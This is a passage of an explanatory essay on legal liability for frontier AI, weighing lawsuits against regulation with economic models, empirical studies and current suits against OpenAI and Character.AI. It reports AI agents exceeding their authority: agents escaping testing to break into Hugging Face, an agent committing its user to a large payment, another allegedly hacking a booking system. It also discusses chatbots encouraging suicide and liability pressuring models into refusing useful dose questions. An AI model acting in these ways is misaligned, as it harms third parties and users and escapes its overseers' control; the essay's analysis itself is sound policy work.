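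Shavell extends this to companies, using taxis as an example. If careful taxi firms don't have to pay when their drivers hit pedestrians, fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the accidents and people take fewer rides. The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers, because customers who know a product's risk can refuse to buy it, while pedestrians have no such choice. Hugging Face was in the same position as the pedestrians, since it had no part in OpenAI's test.

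Suppose the developer in the example has finished its six months of testing, but the market has changed and the model would now earn it only $60 million. The remaining 1 percent chance of disaster still means $100 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the company would not have to pay for that harm because it has taken reasonable care, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would have to pay despite its care, so it would expect to lose $40 million and keeps the model off the market.

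In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are subject to strict liability because the law classes them as abnormally dangerous. In an ordinary road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or the car needed to be so large. Weil expects courts to judge AI developers as they judge drivers, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have waited because those tests were not good enough.

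Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence law. Courts have sometimes found that a company was careless to sell a product at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

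A drug too harmful for anyone to take is an extreme case, though. A frontier model may help millions of people and still carry a small chance of disaster, and the Pennsylvania ruling doesn't show how a court would weigh that benefit against that risk.

### The benefits that a developer can't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which already appeared in the 2024 paper with van der Merwe, is that developers would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the model in the last example would also bring $80 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, such as patients who get a quicker diagnosis. Releasing it would then produce $140 million of benefits and $100 million of expected harm. Strict liability would still stop the release, because the company would receive only $60 million of the benefits.

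The same problem could affect what a model will tell people. If a developer had to pay whenever somebody used its model's advice on medicine doses for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse questions about doses even when an answer would be useful. Ramakrishnan thinks vaccine makers have probably reacted to lawsuits similarly, by making fewer vaccines than would have been good for the public.

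Weil answers that strict liability would hold developers back only when the expected damages came close to the benefits, and that society should want caution then. But this is true only if the benefits go to developers or to customers who pay them. Where the benefits go to other people, Weil would use public subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for AI in general would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would take the money and still train its model to refuse. To change that, the government would have to pay for particular kinds of answer, and it would need to know a great deal about AI to do so sensibly. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for everyday uses of AI, where the benefits are large and widely spread.

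A law could limit strict liability to the worst harms. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Ordinary negligence law would still cover smaller harms. The bill would apply to the $10 billion harm in the example if that harm were property damage.

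This would remove much of the pressure on developers to refuse ordinary questions, but not all of it. The bill counts harm from a single event or total harm over any 12 months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year, which would make its developer strictly liable for them. Counting only deaths from a single event would reduce the pressure further, but it would also let a developer avoid strict liability for a model that contributed to many separate deaths.

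### When the company might not have to pay

Now suppose the developer expects a court to make it pay only 30 percent of the time, rather than every time, because victims may not learn who hurt them, may lack proof or may never sue. Its expected damages fall to $150 million if it releases now and $30 million if it tests first. Testing saves it $120 million in expected damages but costs $200 million, so it releases the model at once.

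The harm to other people is the same as before. The company has changed its mind only because it thinks it will probably escape.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, studied this problem for criminals. A thief who considers the odds cares about both the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment, and a government can change either. If the chance of being caught halves and the fine doubles, the expected cost to the thief stays the same. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made much the same point more than 150 years earlier.

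The right size of damages follows from a short calculation. Call the harm H, the chance that the company has to pay p, and the damages D. After an accident, the company expects to pay p × D. To make that equal to the harm, a court must set

p × D = H, so D = H / p

A court should therefore multiply the harm by 1/p. In the example, 1/0.3 is about 3.3, so $10 billion of harm leads to damages of about $33.3 billion. The company's expected damages go back to $500 million without testing and $100 million with it, so the company waits.

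| What the company expects | Cost of releasing now | Cost of testing first | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will never have to pay | $0 | $200 million | Release now |
| It will certainly pay in full | $500 million | $300 million | Test first |
| It has a 30% chance of paying in full | $150 million | $230 million | Release now |
| It has a 30% chance of paying 3.3 times the harm | $500 million | $300 million | Test first |

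Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this reasoning to American courts. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the example, compensatory damages would be $10 billion and punitive damages the other $23.3 billion.

American courts do not work this way. Weil told AXRP that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages. A developer that was merely careless would usually owe only the $10 billion, even if it had expected to escape liability.

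*Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, objects that the full multiplier is almost never necessary and that other remedies can deter just as well, often at much less cost to the defendant. In the example, any award above about $16.7 billion would make the company test under strict liability. But a court would need to know the cost of testing to work out that figure. The smaller award would also leave the company expecting to pay for only half of the harm, so it might release a model that it should keep off the market.

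Courts would also struggle to estimate the chance that a developer will escape liability. A company that comes forward, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, is much more likely to have to pay. If a court still multiplied the damages by 3.3, other companies would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose the harm they do. This would reserve the larger penalty for those developers, and a court could apply it without knowing the exact odds of escaping liability.

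### When rivals are racing

The six months of testing may cost more than $200 million if a rival uses the time to take the lead. If being first is worth another $300 million, waiting costs the company $500 million and saves it $400 million in expected damages. The company therefore releases the model early, even though it is certain to pay for any harm.

Much of the $300 million isn't a loss to society, because the rival gains what the company loses. Testing still costs society about $200 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm, but the company has a good commercial reason to skip it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil concedes that winner-take-all races may distort companies' decisions in ways that liability doesn't correct.

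Now suppose that two developers face the same choice, and whichever releases first takes $300 million from the other. If both release early, neither gains a lead, and each expects to pay $500 million in damages. If both wait, each spends $200 million on testing and expects to pay $100 million in damages. Each would be $200 million better off if both waited, but each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does.

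Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the best economic argument for the coordinated pacing that Amodei proposes. Full liability prevents the dilemma when the lead is worth less than $200 million, because each company then prefers to wait whatever its rival does. When the lead is worth more, the companies need a binding agreement, a rule that applies to both, or damages larger than the harm. With a lead worth $300 million, damages above $12.5 billion would be enough if both companies were certain to pay. But a court would have to guess the value of the lead to set them, and they wouldn't slow a foreign rival that American courts couldn't reach.

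Some lawsuits already claim that competition led OpenAI to cut its testing short. Ramakrishnan cites several complaints over suicides and a killing, including one from the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Raine complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by a day, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. If the allegation is true, the prospect of lawsuits did not deter OpenAI from cutting months of testing to a week for a one-day lead, though the company may have thought the risk was low.

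### Shavell's test for choosing between lawsuits and rules

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), Shavell set out four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better if companies know more about the risk than officials do. It works worse if a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape a lawsuit. The fourth factor is what each system costs to run. Shavell thought countries had mostly chosen sensibly, by leaving everyday accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

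A frontier developer might do more harm than it could pay for, and a rich one may be able to escape a lawsuit. Both possibilities favour regulation, at least for the largest harms. Comparing liability with regulation also requires a closer look at what developers know and what each system would cost.

Developers know more about their models than officials do. In the example, only the company is likely to know that testing would cut the chance of harm from 5 percent to 1 percent. An official might order six months of testing for every model, even one where testing would cut the chance only from 5 percent to 4 percent. Testing that model would cost $200 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, so a company that had to pay for the harm would skip it.

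Courts that use the Hand formula have the same trouble as officials, because they need to know the odds of harm and the cost of testing. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Weil told AXRP that even a jury estimating the size of a risk has an easier job than a regulator, who must also know what to do about it.

But a developer has to find out about a risk before it can act on it, and the fear of creating records that could be used in a lawsuit can discourage it from looking. Liability can also give a developer a reason to let anyone download its model, which is riskier than keeping the model on its own servers. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can keep logs when customers use a model on its servers, but usually can't tell who is using a model that anyone can download. Victims of a cyberattack would therefore find it harder to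 prove which downloadable model the attackers used. Strict liability doesn't remove this incentive, because victims still have to prove which model caused the harm.

Outsiders can't easily find the dangers that developers miss. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the experts who could testify against a frontier developer used to work for one. Some may still own shares in their former employer, and independent testing groups often depend on developers for access to their models. Developers' greater knowledge is therefore a good reason both to let them choose their precautions and to require them to look for dangers and let independent people check their work.

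Ramakrishnan at first resisted such rules but came to favour them. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing, and called for independent evaluators or officials with legal power to check that developers were investigating their risks.

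The cost of running courts or inspections matters less for frontier AI than for most other activities. Lawsuits take up the time of lawyers, witnesses and judges mostly after somebody has suffered harm, while a government has to pay inspectors even when nothing goes wrong. This is a strong argument for leaving ordinary accidents to the courts, because no government could inspect everything that millions of people do. But there are only a few frontier developers, and 50 evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, a tenth of the cost of the testing in the example.

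Lawsuits over a rare disaster might cost about the same on average. If the $10 billion harm led to $500 million in legal costs, a 5 percent chance of that harm would add $25 million to the expected cost of an early release. Both sums are small compared with the $400 million of expected harm that testing would prevent. Legal costs matter much more when a model does a little harm to each of many people, because each victim may lose less than a lawyer would charge. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, can reduce that problem.

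A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that using both is generally better than relying on one. Regulators don't know enough to set the right precautions for every company, and liability alone doesn't make companies careful enough if they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A rule can therefore set a minimum that every company must meet, and liability can give a company a reason to do more if it knows its model is unusually dangerous. In the example, the rule might require three months of testing, and the threat of damages might persuade the developer to continue for another three.

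## Have lawsuits and penalties made other industries safer?

These calculations depend on companies taking more care when they expect to pay for harm. Economists can test this by checking whether accidents became more common after a change in the law made lawsuits less of a threat.

Researchers had an early chance to study this question in the 1970s, when several governments adopted no-fault car insurance. It pays injured people whoever caused the crash and replaces some or all lawsuits. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed this research for Jotwell, reports that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which went furthest in replacing lawsuits. Others used data from American states and found no effect. Later research on hospitals, aircraft and medical devices is also divided.

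### Hospitals after states capped damages

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared 22 measures of avoidable injury at hospitals in these five states and in 26 states that adopted no cap in those years, using discharge records from 1999 to 2010. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the 26 states from the change in the five, so that a national trend isn't mistaken for an effect of the caps.

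Preventable injuries rose gradually after the caps, but deaths did not noticeably increase. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), a policy paper that argues against caps, reports that a 2020 version of the study put the rise in injuries at 16 percent and that malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31 percent. An earlier draft of the study had estimated a 10 to 15 percent rise in injuries.

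Engstrom found this surprising, because doctors bear so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums usually don't depend on how often patients have sued them.

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no sign that caps on malpractice damages made care worse. They used a national survey of hospital records going back to 1977 and measured outcomes such as deaths in hospital after heart attacks and injuries to mothers in childbirth. In a draft of the paper, the estimated effects were close to zero and fairly precise, so a large effect is unlikely.

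Frakes and Jena also studied states that changed the standard for judging doctors. Many states used to judge doctors by the customs of other doctors nearby, and about 16 of them switched to a national standard during the study period. The switch required more of doctors where local care had been poor, and care there improved. Care did not get worse where it had been unusually good, even though doctors there could now legally do less. Frakes and Jena compare a new standard to a new speed limit, and a damages cap to a smaller speeding fine.

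Larger damages for negligence give an AI developer little reason to run better tests if weak tests are normal in its industry. Legislators might achieve more by specifying what a careful developer must do.

Most other studies of malpractice have found no link between liability and the quality of care, according to Mello, Frakes and colleagues' 2020 review of 37 of them, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*. Needleman objects that many of the studies were too small to detect a link. He says that in all but one of the studies of tort reform, the estimates were consistent with worse care when liability fell, even if they weren't statistically significant.

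Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally don't harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members stand to gain from caps, paid for the review. One unusually clear test in the review compares patients who can sue with active-duty soldiers treated on military bases, who can't. Doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for the soldiers. A related study of births in the military system found no effect on the health of mothers or babies.

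Caps on malpractice damages may well have caused some extra injuries, but the evidence that they increased deaths is weak. Doctors are also a poor comparison for frontier developers, because a company that pays damages out of its own funds has more reason to respond to liability than a doctor whose insurer pays and doesn't raise the premium.

### Small aircraft after their makers stopped being liable

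In 1994 Congress ended makers' product liability for small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that cut-off to study what happened when owners and passengers could no longer count on suing the maker. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent.

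Aircraft owners became more careful, largely by flying less and flying differently. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the opposite tendency, in which people take less care when somebody else will bear the cost.

The study can't show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because they had built these aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them. It is better evidence about how customers behave. A business that gives an AI agent access to its bank account might supervise the agent less closely if it expected the developer to cover any loss. This moral hazard matters less when the victim is a stranger who never chose to use the agent.

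Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new aircraft. Nelson and Drews (2008) found in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and estimated that this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes, which crash more often. The estimate attributes the fall in sales to liability, but the recession and high interest rates of the early 1980s probably contributed.

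The same thing could happen with AI if fear of lawsuits delayed a model that was safer than the one it replaced. But an AI developer can retire an old model from its own servers overnight, while an aircraft maker can't retire planes it has sold. The developer still can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Medical devices that no longer needed clearance

The closest comparison with the choice over AI comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has let some medical devices go on sale without the review they used to need. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies several decades of these decisions.

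The FDA divides medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence. A Class II device usually needs a lighter clearance, which requires its maker to show that it is much like a device already on the market. Makers of Class I devices generally just have to register their factories.

When the FDA moved ventilator tubing and other devices from Class II to Class I, their makers no longer needed FDA clearance, but they lost the protection from lawsuits that courts in the 1990s had often given to makers of cleared devices. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations linked to these devices then fell by 61 to 71 percent compared with what would have happened without the change. Deaths may have fallen too, but that estimate is much less certain because each type of device had been linked to only about one death every five years.

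Rogers has two good reasons for thinking lawsuits caused the improvement. Safety improved most at large companies, which had more to lose in court than small ones that could go bankrupt. In 2015, the FDA also deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had no legal protection left to lose, and safety did not measurably change.

This is the best statistical evidence here that liability can replace approval. It also suggests that wealth can make a company easier to deter if it expects to lose in court.

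But these were mostly old products with a good record, which is why the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers found that deregulation turned out better the longer a type of device had been on the market. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimated effect on the severity of reported problems became favourable only once the type had been on the market for about 63 years. People are still discovering how frontier AI can fail. At that stage, a product's maker doesn't know which precautions to take, and testing before release is more valuable.

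### Punishment and inspection

Researchers know less about what fines and prosecutions achieve. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. It grouped the measures into laws, punishments, regulatory policy (including inspections) and combinations of these.

Regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations of measures worked more reliably. Schell-Busey and colleagues connect this to responsive regulation, in which officials start with persuasion and turn to harsher penalties if a company doesn't cooperate.

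The criminologist John Braithwaite, who developed that approach, welcomed the review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted that most of its tests relied on studies with limitations. The research organisation 3ie, which grades evidence reviews, gives Schell-Busey and colleagues' review a low confidence rating. The studies also cover many different offences, and a weak average effect doesn't prove that the threat of prison wouldn't influence the head of an AI company.

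Still, the result fits Becker's point about the chance of being caught. Regular inspections raise that chance, while a severe criminal law that prosecutors almost never use leaves it close to zero.

### Is product liability worth what it costs?

Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1998 how courts could set damages to deter companies, but they later doubted that much of this deterrence was needed. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argued that lawsuits may add little, because a company whose products hurt its customers will lose sales anyway and many products have to meet safety rules. They thought that studies of several widely sold products supported this. Getting one dollar to a victim through the courts also costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

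Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence was far too thin to justify giving up on deterrence. They also objected to judging tort law only by accidents prevented and money spent. They argued that letting an injured person hold a company to account in court has value even if it doesn't make the company more careful.

Neither side was writing about AI, but Polinsky and Shavell's argument is much weaker when applied to it. They were discussing harm to a company's own customers, and they accepted that liability may be worthwhile where market forces and regulation are weak. Federal regulation of frontier AI is weak, and so are market forces when the victim isn't a customer. For example, a break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI's customers little reason to leave.

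Market forces probably work better for chatbots that give bad advice, since the people hurt are often the users. But this depends on users noticing that the advice was bad, and a parent whose child has grown attached to a chatbot may not know what it has been telling the child.

### Products that lawsuits kept off the market

One attraction of liability is that people can do harmless work without first getting permission, but research on medical implants suggests that liability may still stop some of that work.

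Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. Other companies that sold polymers to implant makers realised that they could face similar suits. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that the higher liability risk greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on patents for polymers. The suppliers could give up a small market and carry on with the rest of their business, while the implant makers had no other source for some of their materials.

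A frontier developer could do something similar. Many smaller companies build products on its models, and it could refuse to serve hospitals or power companies if a lawsuit from one of them might cost the developer more than those customers would ever pay it. It would give up little revenue, but patients might go without a useful product.

Lawsuits that have begun seem to do narrower damage to innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a study of leading medical device companies, found that defendants became less likely to introduce new products, as did other companies selling the same category of device. It found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. Some of the missing products may have been dangerous, in which case the lawsuits prevented harm.

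Approval can hold back innovation too. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to the lighter Class II review, Rogers found that patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent. Smaller and less experienced companies accounted for the largest increases, which supports Sacks's complaint that approval favours incumbents. Device makers in one survey put the average cost of Class III approval at $75 million, which OpenAI could afford far more easily than a start-up could. Serious injuries did not clearly increase after the change, although Rogers's preferred estimate suggests that hospitalisations rose.

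These studies give good reason to think that liability holds back some useful work. They don't show whether it holds back more than approval does, because they cover different products and different legal changes.

### What carries over to AI

Doctors, aircraft makers and device makers all faced regulators as well as lawsuits. States license doctors, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and pilots, and the FDA supervises even the makers of Class I devices. Researchers were therefore mostly measuring what liability adds to regulation, while some of Sacks's allies want to rely almost entirely on liability for AI.

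Liability could improve safety more in AI than it did in hospitals, because regulators have left so much undone. But a person suing a frontier developer would often lack the safety rules and inspection reports that help victims win other lawsuits.

The studies also needed data on many accidents. Private and recreational flying in the United States had roughly 2,000 accidents a year in the mid-1990s. Zabinski and Black had hospital records from 31 states but still pooled their measures because each kind of injury was rare.

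Some harm from AI may be common enough to study in this way. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so if one state made developers liable for dangerous medical advice, researchers could compare injuries there with injuries elsewhere. But a developer might respond by changing the model for the whole country. Injuries would then fall equally in every state, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing.

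Break-ins by escaped agents are much rarer, at least among the cases that companies have disclosed, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Suppose liability would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of going 20 years without one would be about 67 percent (0.98²⁰) without liability and about 82 percent (0.99²⁰) with it. After 20 such years, someone who started out thinking it equally likely that liability had this effect or none would be only about 55 percent confident that it worked.

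Counting catastrophes would be just as poor a way to judge an approval rule. But evaluators inside a company can count more frequent events, such as a model escaping its test environment, and can demand repairs before anyone is hurt. A court would usually hear about the escape only if someone outside the company was harmed and sued.

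## What can people harmed by AI win in court today?

In the United States, most people who want compensation for harm from AI have to rely on ordinary tort law. To win a negligence claim, they must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by being careless, that its carelessness harmed them, and that they suffered a kind of loss for which courts award money. In a product liability claim, they must prove that the product was defective instead of proving that the developer was careless.

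So far, several families have won settlements on these claims after suing Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Judges have let some suits against OpenAI go ahead, but none is known to have reached a verdict.

### What a claimant has to prove

AI developers, like everyone else, have a general duty to take reasonable care not to physically injure other people. Courts are much less willing to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss or emotional distress. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face mostly costs the victim money, for investigators, new credentials and lost working time, so a judge might dismiss a negligence claim without asking whether OpenAI was careless. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, as breaking into a company's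 servers surely does.

Courts also hesitate to make one party pay for another person's crime. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

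That defence looks weaker in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI considered alerting the police months before the shooting, because the future shooter was describing mass violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders decided only to close the account, and the shooter opened another.

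Those facts make it hard for OpenAI to call the danger unforeseeable, but a company that foresees a crime doesn't always have a duty to report it. In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), California's Supreme Court required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. The court based that duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, so judges would have to decide whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users.

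The Tumbler Ridge survivors also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack, partly because Twitter had treated the group's supporters like any other users. ChatGPT writes a separate reply to each user, so the survivors have a better argument than the Twitter plaintiffs did that it gave the shooter personal help. They would still have trouble showing that OpenAI knowingly took part.

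When a developer owes a duty of care, the claimant must show what a careful developer would have done differently. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Most claimants will therefore have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable safety practice. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

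A developer can't escape liability simply by showing that its rivals were just as careless. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. Those owners could have bought radios, but nobody sells a reliable way to stop a very capable model from misbehaving, so a claimant may have to argue that the developer should have waited.

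Carelessness is also hard to prove when nobody can fully explain why a model acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need that explanation. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself, without examining the car's data. That inference is easy because everybody agrees cars should stop at red lights. People disagree much more about what a chatbot should do when a user talks about suicide, because ending the conversation might also be dangerous.

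The claimant must then show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This is difficult in a suicide case, because suicide usually has several causes and the developer can argue that the person would have died anyway. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a simpler case, in which the parents of a Chinese woman allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If the chat log contains the schedule and doctors can link her death to the reduced doses, her parents won't have to explain how the model produced the schedule.

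The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness, but a developer can't predict every route an agent might take. Lior has argued that foreseeing the general kind of failure should be enough. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) agrees that this helps establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame when several parties contributed.

One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to arrange access, but not to commit him to a large payment. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where it went beyond the task its user had authorised, and assign responsibility from that point.

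Courts already divide damages among defendants according to their share of the fault. In an AI case, the defendants might include the developer, a cloud provider, the company that turned the model into an agent, and the user. Lior thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies should bear a share if their choices in hosting or deploying a model contributed to the harm.

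Some victims have lost too little to make legal action worthwhile. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. The person who lost the place has a fair complaint, but the claim would be worth about the price of a class, which is too little for a lawyer to take it on.

### Is a chatbot a product?

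If a chatbot is a product, a claimant can argue that its design was defective or that it lacked a proper warning, and can also sue companies that supplied parts of it. The best-known ruling on this came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, decided that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed.

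Conway also let claims against Google continue on the theory that it had supplied part of the product. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to treat them as speech at that early stage. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

Claimants who win this argument gain less than the term "strict liability" suggests. To show that a design was defective, they must in many states identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. In practice, this is close to showing that the developer was careless.

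Product liability law also fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, because OpenAI was testing the agents on its own computers. The law concerns things that companies sell or distribute, and Ramakrishnan identifies internal use of a model as one of its gaps.

Section 230, the law that shields platforms from many suits over their users' posts, seems to be a smaller obstacle. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided, whereas ChatGPT composes its own answers. In 2008, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a website loses the protection if it helps to create the unlawful content. The defence might be stronger when a model only repeats a passage from another website.

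### The suits over deaths and injuries

Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states, on terms they did not disclose. The settlements ended the cases sooner than trials would have, but the public learned little about what had gone wrong, and no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

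The number of suits against OpenAI has risen quickly. Stan counted more than 20 in June 2026. By September 4, Harrison Dupré had counted more than 50 that blamed ChatGPT for psychological harm, injury or death, including 30 new ones over Tumbler Ridge, where families had already filed seven in April.

Many of the California cases are now before one judge in San Francisco. The court combined twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed thoughts of suicide and told people how to harm themselves. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the suit Adam Raine's family filed in August 2025.

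A year after the Raines sued, the court was still settling which lawyers would lead the claimants' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six for the claimants. Microsoft is also a defendant. Combining the cases lets families share the cost of experts and documents, but makes each family wait for decisions that affect all of them.

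A federal case may move sooner. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. OpenAI wanted the case to wait for related state court proceedings, but Seeborg ruled that those would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

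Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a woman's allegations that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. A week after she sued, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on May 6. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required it to do almost nothing new. A judge would need much stronger evidence to order a change that affected every user.

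Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the claimants, announced three more negligence suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A mother and her two children also filed a proposed class action that autumn over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

### Suits by state governments

A family suing over a suicide has to prove that ChatGPT helped cause it, but a state can often win under its consumer protection law by proving that OpenAI misled the public, without showing that the deception injured anyone in particular.

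The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 rely mainly on this argument. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data. They cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

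Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts, though they share lawyers and their complaints share long passages of text. OpenAI therefore has to defend similar claims before eight judges, plus a ninth in Florida, and winning in one state doesn't end the case in another. OpenAI said in response to the October suits that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

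Florida had sued first, on June 1, and its suit names Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, alleges that they put speed and profit ahead of safety and ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. Uthmeier wants damages, an injunction, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 for each violation.

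On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would face something close to the approval rule that Sacks opposes, but the order would come from a state court and bind only OpenAI.

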